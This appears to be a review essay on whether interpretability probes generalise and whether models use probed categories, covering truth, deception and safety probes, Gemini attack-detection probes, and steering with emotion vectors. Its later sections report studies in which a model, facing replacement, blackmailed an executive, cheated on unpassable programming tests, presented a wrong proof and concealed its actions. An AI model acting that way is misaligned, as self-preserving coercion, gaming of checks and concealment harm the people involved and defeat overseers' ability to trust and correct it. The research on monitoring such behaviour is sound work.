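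Negated statements also help to separate truth from likelihood. True statements are usually more likely to appear in text than false ones, so a probe could be detecting likely text instead of truth. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study discussed below, a researcher who co-wrote Marks and Tegmark's paper reported that this relationship reverses for negated statements. The correlation between truth and the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Truth probes for that model still often transferred well to these negated statements, which a detector of likely text would not do.

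Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometric explanation for the original failure. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activation as

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the mean for that set of statements. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ reverses under negation. A mean-difference probe fitted to affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, the true ones lie from the false ones along $t_G - t_P$, so the gap that the probe measures is proportional to

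$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe transfers. If they are equally long, it performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones.

Poulis and colleagues observed each of these cases at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements was nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probe's AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probe transferred well by the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. The two shares were equal at layer 12, and after that the general direction dominated.

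*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard. Still, the layer results make it more plausible that the original failure was specific to particular models, layers and training sets rather than general to language models. They don't establish a universal truth direction, though. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts and became unreliable when judging a statement required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

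### Feature labels in another language

Translation changes the wording more drastically. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used it to test automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. A feature labelled "political leaders" should respond to a sentence about a political leader in any language the model understands. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, selected features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and counted how often those features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

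At layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, the features missed 7.3 percent of English paraphrases and 30.1 percent of Serbian versions. At layer 16, they missed 14.8 and 21.0 percent. Part of the gap comes from the selection, because every selected feature had already responded to an English version of the sentence. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds.

Serbian also allows a fairer comparison, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Neither script was used to select the features. At layer 53, the features missed 25.6 percent of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6 percent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. These misses show that someone who uses one feature as a detector can't infer its coverage from its label. They don't show that the model failed to understand the sentences, since related features may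 have responded instead.

### New sources and topics

*How well do truth probes generalise?* was an early large test of transfer between sources. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, combining eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on all the datasets. It scored the probes by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the target dataset. Among probes from the middle and later layers, 36 percent had a recovered accuracy above 80 percent. The best probe, trained on questions about the topic of an encyclopaedia entry, averaged 92.8 percent.

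This is good evidence that the datasets have something in common, but recovered accuracy is a generous measure. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 65 percent of the time, random guessing recovers 77 percent of that accuracy. For most datasets, the study also scored probes on whether they ranked the right answer to a question above a wrong one, so it didn't test whether one threshold would work everywhere.

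Later work found sharper limits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for each kind transferred well to the others but failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model gives one answer when asked neutrally and switches when a user with impressive credentials prefers another. A developer who had tested only the five kinds of truth might well have called the probe a lie detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that the format of the text can matter too, since a truth probe trained on bare statements could struggle in chats.

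A probe's advantage over a text classifier can also shrink on data from a new source. Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors that pairs toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. The probes' average lead fell from 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest to 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another on OR-Bench. In Sadhu and colleagues' audit of compliance detectors, the average lead over word counts disappeared on held-out datasets.

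Probes for language proficiency lost even more. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on the activations of seven models to predict language learners' levels on a standard European scale. They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, and scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error more the further it is from the right level. On a random split, the probes averaged 0.587, against 0.446 for a baseline that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words. On collections left out of training, the probes averaged 0.379 and the baseline 0.336, so most of the probes' advantage had depended on having examples from the same collection.

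The clinical probes did poorly on new topics too, with a median AUROC of 0.580. The AUROC was 0.387 for excessive alcohol use and 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest scores to topics whose claims coincided with a single source and its pattern of grades. Testing on a new topic is therefore a weak test if the probe can still infer the answer from the source.

### Independent labels

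Labels from new annotators test whether a probe has learned the category or one labeller's version of it. But if the new labels follow a different scheme, a low score may mean either that the probe learned the wrong thing or that the schemes measure different things.

Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims from two grading frameworks and tested them on a third. Two of the frameworks came from US expert panels on preventive care and community health, and the other ranked trials by an automatic estimate of their risk of bias. The median AUROC was 0.520, slightly below the 0.531 of a control with shuffled labels. This result rules out the claim that these probes measure strength of evidence in general. It is weaker evidence that the models lack such a measure, because the study converted the three frameworks to one scale. A trial graded "low" for its rank within a database may have little in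 common with a recommendation that a panel based on a whole body of research.

The proficiency study also can't separate the effects of a new language, new topics and a new way of grading, which are combined in the fall in kappa. For five of the nine collections, leaving out the collection also left out its language. Grading methods differed too. Three raters graded the Arabic essays, 37 judges compared pairs of essays in one English collection, and in one Portuguese collection the level came from the course the student was taking.

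Ying and colleagues deliberately changed what the label means. In one dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and true statements are labeled as lies. A perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on those labels. Low scores on this dataset therefore count against a probe only if it was meant to detect broken expectations rather than factual truth, and readers can't tell which was intended without a written definition of the category.

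### Thresholds, frequencies and successor models

AUROC measures ranking, and a probe can keep its ranking on new data while its threshold stops working. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the toxic prompts scored lower overall. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes caught 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts. They also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions.

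The number of false alarms depends on the mix of harmless prompts as well as on how rare the harmful ones are. Suppose a probe flags 35 percent of harmless prompts that sound alarming and 1 percent of other harmless prompts. If 2 percent of harmless traffic sounds alarming, the probe flags about 1.7 percent of harmless prompts. At a company whose customers work in security, the alarming share might be 20 percent, and the probe would flag nearly 8 percent. A test set should therefore match the real traffic in both its mix of harmless prompts and its share of harmful ones.

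The study's main question was whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two successors of the model it was trained on: a chat version and a reasoning model trained on text written by a stronger model. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

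Simple geometry explains part of this. Suppose the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width and $d$ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes form round clouds, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ leaves a separation of $d\cos\theta$. At 30 degrees that is 87 percent of $d$, which lowers an AUROC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. The probes on the reasoning models kept more than this formula predicts, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

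On the reasoning models, the probes' ranking of OR-Bench prompts worsened less than their false-alarm rate did. At the same threshold, they flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 29 to 42 percent on the earlier models. A probe reused on a successor model should at least have its threshold reset.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports that a truth probe was similarly durable. The paper fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged in 15 models, including fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B. On 200 held-out statements, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, but the median true-positive rate was only 0.50 at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

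### Production probes for Gemini

The strongest engineering case comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and every test set differs in kind from the training and validation data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to coding in the validation set. The researchers set each threshold on the validation data, so the test measured whether both the threshold and the probe's ranking of prompts transferred.

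The hardest change for the probes was in prompt length. They were trained on short prompts, and the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
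| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. On short prompts it did nearly as well as the version with sliding windows, which computes the weighted average over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result. On long prompts it missed almost nine attacks in ten, because the harmless text outweighed the attack. No test on short prompts, however large, would have revealed this failure. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

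The probe with sliding windows also missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It missed 42 percent of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent. The overall error score makes these failures less visible because it gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting is sensible when attacks are rare, but readers also need the separate error rates.

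The researchers compared many designs on the test sets before choosing one to study further, so its test scores are probably a little too high. The long prompts were also artificial, with requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories. Even so, few published probes have been evaluated on so many different tests with thresholds set in advance. The results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

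### What a failed transfer shows

A probe that fails on new data hasn't identified the category in general, but the activations may still contain the information. Training may have picked a direction that works only on the original data. The clearest example is the AUROC near 0 on negated statements, where the early-layer scores separated true from false almost perfectly but in reverse order.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-played deception and applied it to three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. They then reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on the target datasets within those directions reached AUROCs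 between 0.869 and 0.950, so the directions contained information that could be used to detect deception in those datasets.

They next searched for a subset of the 100 directions on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. Using 8 to 15 of them raised the two lower scores to about 0.93 and 0.83. The search used labels from the target datasets to choose the directions, so these figures are an upper bound that a developer could not reach without target labels. Some of the gain may also come from the search finding directions where the role-play weights happened to match a cue specific to the target. Repeating the search with arbitrary labels on the role-play data would measure how much of the gain arises this way.

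Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target labels. A language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and rated how general the contrast was. The 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but only 0.662 on sandbagging. A better direction existed for both datasets, but this method came close to matching it only on insider trading.

Ying and colleagues make a similar argument from joint training. They trained a single probe on all their domains at once, including sycophantic lying, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. The result shows that one direction can separate true from false in every domain they tested. It is weaker evidence that the model has a single general representation of truth, because with 8,192 dimensions a probe could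 add together unrelated cues, one for each domain. Testing the probe on a domain left out of the joint training would give better evidence.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes failed transfer as a problem "of orientation, not of absence". Its probes for correct answers, trained on one dataset, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training the probes on several datasets improved results for all five instruction-tuned models, and three of them gained 23 to 42 points on two question sets. GPT-2 models gained at most 5 points, so it's unclear whether they lack the information or the method failed to find it.

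The evidence that a category is absent from a model's activations is stronger when several kinds of probe, trained on plenty of labelled data from the target itself, do no better than a text classifier. The clinical study comes fairly close to this, though it used only linear probes. A single failed transfer is much weaker evidence of absence, and should first be taken as a sign of a problem with the probe.

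### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a probe identifies tokens where a model doubts an answer it has already given. The training labels come from a language model, and the texts are solutions to math problems. A reasonable protocol would have seven steps.

1. **Write the definition.** It should include difficult cases, such as "wait" used as a filler, doubt about the question, and doubt that the model attributes to someone else.
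2. **Collect the test texts.** One set contains new mathematics problems, with no problem shared with the training data. The other comes from a new source, such as code reviews. Taking one token from each document avoids most of the problems with dependent examples.
3. **Label blind.** Two people label each token from the definition and the text alone. At least one of them should have had no part in preparing the training labels.
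4. **Build the text baseline.** It trains on the same labels and receives the same preceding text as the model.
5. **Fix everything.** Using separate development data, the researcher chooses the layer, the pooling method and the threshold, then records them with the scores that would count as success.
6. **Open each test set once.** If the researcher changes the probe after seeing the results, that set becomes development data and the new probe needs a new test.
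7. **Estimate the natural rates.** The researcher runs the frozen probe on ordinary text and has people label a random sample of the tokens it flags and of those it doesn't.

The result then determines how strong a claim the researcher can make.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The annotators often disagree | The definition is too vague for any probe score to support the claim |
| The probe fails on new mathematics problems | The development score came from overfitting or from overlap between examples |
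| The probe and the text baseline tie on both sets | The probe may be useful, but there is no evidence that activations add anything to the text |
| The probe succeeds on mathematics and performs at chance on code reviews | It detects something that accompanies doubt in mathematics, and a probe trained on code reviews could show whether doubt is decodable there |
| AUROC on code reviews is far below 0.5 | The direction has reversed, so the researcher should look for another property, like negation, that changes its sign |
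| AUROC holds on code reviews but the error rates at the fixed threshold do not | The probe ranks tokens correctly and needs a new threshold, which the researcher must check on new data |
| Both sets give good scores, but most flags in ordinary text are wrong | The probe can support comparisons between groups of texts but not decisions about single tokens |
| The probe passes every test and beats the baseline | It identifies doubt, as defined, in this model and in text like these two sources |

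A researcher who can label only one test set by hand should usually take it from a new source. Success on that set rules out more alternative explanations than success on the same number of examples from the original source would. A failure is harder to diagnose, though, because wording, topic and style all change at once.

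## Whether the model uses the category

A probe for doubt could pass every test in that protocol even if the model ignored the information the probe reads. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the later layers used only $a$. If $b$ recorded whether a token expressed doubt, a probe on $b$ would be right on every held-out set, yet changing $b$ would never change the model's output. A larger test set can't detect this, because a probe's score doesn't depend on the model's output. To find out whether a model uses a category, researchers have to control what was useful for the model to learn, or change its activations and observe the effect on its output.

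### Properties the training task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) varied whether a grammatical property could help a model do its task. They trained small sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help an encoder choose between the three answers. They trained the same encoders on an equally large set with mixed tenses for comparison. They then trained probes to predict tense from each encoder's vectors, using separate sentences in both tenses. They repeated the experiment twice, once with training sentences whose subjects were all singular and once with training sentences whose objects were all singular. The table gives the probe accuracies for one encoder, where chance is 50 percent.

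| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent, which was still above chance and nearly the same in both conditions. In an artificial task, the right answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. The encoders also retained whether the letter "c" occurred later in a string, even when "c" was random noise. Smaller encoders retained less of this, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information the task doesn't require.

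The control was slightly imperfect, because a parser selected the sentences and its tense labels matched the probing dataset's only 89 percent of the time. A more important limit is that almost any property of language helps somewhat to predict the next word of varied text. For a language model, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the information in a particular layer affects a particular behaviour.

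### Removing a direction

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its activations and measuring the change in its predictions.

1. Train a linear probe for the property and take its weight vector $w$.
2. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

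3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions, since any deletion can do damage.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so BERT was correct about 94 percent of the time before any removal.

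| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
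| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest cases of information that is present but unused. Probes found the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the same answer, but deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. This holds only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word being predicted and deleted phrase boundaries from middle layers, the predictions got somewhat worse.

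The part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses the category, partly because its errors were the kind expected if part-of-speech information were missing. When words were hidden from the model, deleting the information about the 12 classes cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent, but accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT began to put words like "rotate" and "final" where "and" and "a" belonged. The dependency result is much weaker evidence, since removing any 738 of the 768 directions would destroy almost all the information.

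Elazar and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy on a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property damaged the model's performance. With only six properties, that correlation is too uncertain to mean much, and the results for individual properties are more convincing.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the variation in BERT's activations, and a probe's direction may carry far more. A stricter control would remove random directions that carry as much variation as the probe's, or the directions for an unrelated property. As a different check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependencies, so removing the dependency directions had evidently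 removed other information too.

### Adding a direction

The other main intervention, steering, pushes activations towards a category. The researcher takes a direction $v$, often the mean difference between two classes, and chooses a layer, a set of tokens and a strength $\alpha$. While the model runs, the researcher replaces each chosen activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher adds the category's direction to the model's activations at several strengths, including negative ones, and compares the model's behaviour. Adding any large enough vector disrupts a model, so the researcher also needs to repeat the procedure with random vectors of equal length. Directions for other concepts are a stricter control, because the later layers are more likely to respond to them than to random vectors.

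Removal tests whether a behaviour depends on the information, while steering tests whether the later layers respond to it, and the results can disagree. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 neurons (the single numbers in an activation) in each of several layers of a multilingual BERT by their importance for properties such as gender and tense. They used three rankings, two from probes and one from the difference between class means. They then shifted the top neurons towards the other class and counted how often the model produced the same word with the other value, such as a feminine form in place of a masculine one.

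Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49 percent of the predictions wrong, and 37 percent of all predictions were errors of the intended kind. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made only 1 percent wrong, and none of those errors were of the intended kind. Someone who had only zeroed the neurons would have concluded that the model did not use them.

The neurons that were best for probing were not the ones with the most effect on the output. One of the probe-based rankings gave the highest probe accuracy for small sets of neurons. But for Spanish gender in layer 12, shifting that ranking's top 110 neurons produced only 16 percent of intended errors, while shifting 60 neurons chosen by mean difference produced 35 percent. However, Antverg and Belinkov moved the top neuron by eight times the natural difference between the classes, and later layers may respond much less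 to the smaller differences that occur in ordinary text.

### How interventions can mislead

A probe's direction may also reflect properties other than the one it was trained to detect. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) give the example of a researcher who wants to remove gender from the representation used by a profession classifier. They prove that if gender and profession are correlated in the hardest training examples, a standard probe for gender will also put weight on profession, even if the gender features alone would give it perfect accuracy.

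A small calculation shows the consequence. Let an activation have two coordinates, $m$ for profession and $g$ for gender, and let the classifier use only the sign of $m$. If the gender probe has the slanted direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, removing it changes the profession coordinate to

$$m' = m - 0.6\,(0.6m + 0.8g) = 0.64m - 0.48g$$

A person with $m = 1$ and $g = 2$ has $m' = -0.32$ after the removal, so the classifier gets the profession wrong. If $g = -2$ instead, $m' = 1.6$ and the classifier gets it right. The classifier did not use gender before the removal but does afterwards. A researcher who applied amnesic probing would see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender. Kumar and colleagues also observed the problem in trained text classifiers, and it was worse when the property and the task were more strongly correlated.

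An intervention can also fail to remove what it targets. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They changed the information in the activation about whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to measure completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the targeted information, and selectivity is how well it preserved the information about the other noun. Both run from 0 to 1.

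Removing number with INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that used the same classifiers to flip the number between singular and plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity, and it made BERT choose the wrong verb form nearly every time. Canby and colleagues suggest that flipping works better because a noun with the opposite number exists, while an English noun with no number doesn't. The probes used to score INLP had therefore not been trained on activations like the ones it produces, which may partly explain its low completeness score. Selectivity is also easier to achieve in this test than in practice, because the test checked only one other property.

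Even removing a category completely and selectively can fail to show that the model uses it, if the model can produce the same output another way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and the earlier network with two copies of its input is an example. Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher deletes. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

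Given these weaknesses, the most convincing result is a specific change, such as determiners turning into nouns or a verb switching to the plural. Such a change is much harder to explain in other ways than a general loss of accuracy.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used steering to connect labelled directions with behaviour that matters for safety. The researchers, at Anthropic, began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about a character experiencing that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This produced about 205,000 stories, each labelled with the emotion Claude was told to write about. As a check, the researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions, or roughly one story in 700.

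The researchers ran the stories through the same model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. The vector for each emotion is the difference between the mean for its own stories and the average over all emotions. The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

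The researchers then tested the emotion vectors on other documents. The highest-scoring passages matched the emotion words, but checking the strongest examples is a weak test. A harder test used prompts that differed only in a number. The larger the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking, the more active the "afraid" vector was and the less active the "calm" vector was. Vocabulary can't easily explain this, since the prompts had nearly the same words.

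Another probe from the study shows why tests on natural text were necessary. The researchers trained it on dialogues to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker didn't express it. On held-out dialogues, it chose the correct emotion from 15 options 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent by chance. On natural documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe had probably overfitted, and they didn't treat it as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

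The steering experiments covered preferences and misbehaviour. To measure preferences, the researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activity without steering predicted the model's preferences.

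In a test of blackmail, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 percent of the typical length of an activation, raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0. Adding "calm" also lowered the rate to 0, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66 percent. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent under strong steering against "desperate" to about 70 percent under equally strong steering towards it.

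The other emotions serve as a control. Steering toward "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the increase isn't a general effect of steering. Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain it either, because "sad" is also unpleasant.

### What steering adds to the labels

These experiments make the labels more credible. The stories' labels did not mention blackmail or programming tests, yet steering with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors changed both behaviours in the ways the words suggest. A vector that captured only the stories' length or style would be unlikely to do this. The results with negative steering also suggest that the unsteered model's behaviour depended partly on these vectors' directions, although subtracting a fixed vector can push an activation past zero into a state that never normally occurs.

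Steering can't show which part of a vector does the work. Suppose $v = e + c$, where $e$ is the emotion and $c$ is something that tends to accompany it in the stories, such as a character running out of options. For a small push, the change in a behaviour score $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx \alpha\, g^\top e + \alpha\, g^\top c$$

where $g$ describes how sensitive the behaviour is to each coordinate of the activation. If $g^\top e$ were zero, the vector would still steer the model through $c$, and every experiment with $v$ would come out the same. Steering also doesn't measure how often a token that scores high on "desperate" really belongs to a desperate passage. That takes independently labelled text.

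Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still contain confounds from the dataset. They also write that many other representations must contribute to blackmail and cheating, and that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that confounding is built into the method. Stories about desperate people are also stories about people with few options left, so the "desperate" vector may represent the situation instead of the emotion. As evidence, Peiris cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the "desperate" signal rose while the model failed at a task and fell once it found a shortcut. In one episode, activation of positive emotion vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

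The general point is sound, but the evidence doesn't strongly favour one reading, because a person who believed a wrong proof would also feel satisfied. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate, which it often did not. This isn't decisive either, because people can act out of desperation without showing it. Peiris later says the same experiment changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

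Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, since the published analysis of those episodes used SAE features instead. If the vectors' activations didn't change, they would be missing an important kind of misbehaviour, which would matter a great deal for monitoring. But the result wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents, because concealment may be unemotional. A more direct test would vary desperation and lack of options independently in new stories, with calm characters who have run out of options and desperate characters who still have plenty.

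### The open-weight reproduction

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same number of emotions, topics and stories. The results that depend on reading the activations mostly replicated. The intended vector scored highest in 9 of the 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. The number tests gave the expected trend in 19 of 24 cases. The "hostile" vector correlated at −0.71 with the model's preferences, close to the −0.74 for Claude.

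The steering results did not support the original claim that positive emotions make activities more attractive. Steering with "content", a positive emotion, lowered preference scores by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction. Hong still sees strong causal structure, because the effects had a correlation of −0.96 with the vectors' ordinary relation to preference. Hong suggests that positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly. The correlation does show that the vectors have some systematic effect, but it doesn't support the original claim.

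Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of preference scores. That range was 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effect of the positive emotion was about 46 times smaller, so the narrower range can't fully explain the difference. The difference may be partly because Hong steered one layer and the original study steered several. So far, the reproduction supports the claim that emotion categories are decodable in a second model, but not the claim about how that model uses them.

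### Why a monitor may not need a used category

Despite all these doubts, a probe can still be useful for monitoring. If the "desperate" vector rises before a model cheats, it can serve as a warning whether it represents an emotion or a situation, or is a by-product that affects nothing. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), proposes this use and suggests that one general signal might work better than a list of specific bad behaviours.

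The steering results show what happens when researchers alter activations along the vector, but a monitor has to work on unaltered activations. The study's most direct evidence for monitoring comes from six versions of the blackmail prompt, each run fifty times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores, even before the model began its answer. Six prompts are too few to estimate how many cases a monitor would catch.

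The study also contains likely false alarms. The "desperate" vector activated when the model read another person's pleading email, and again when the model was using up its token budget in an ordinary programming session. The vector is also likely to miss some misbehaviour. Steering against "nervous" increased blackmail while the model's reasoning sounded confident, so some misbehaviour may occur without any sign of desperation.

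Whether the model uses the category can still affect how long a monitor keeps working. If the model doesn't rely on a signal, later training could erase it without changing the model's behaviour, and the monitor would stop working with no visible sign. Training is less likely to erase a signal that drives misbehaviour and leave the misbehaviour intact, though this could happen if a second pathway also produced the misbehaviour. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to mask them instead, so developers who rely on such a monitor would need to retest it after each round of training.
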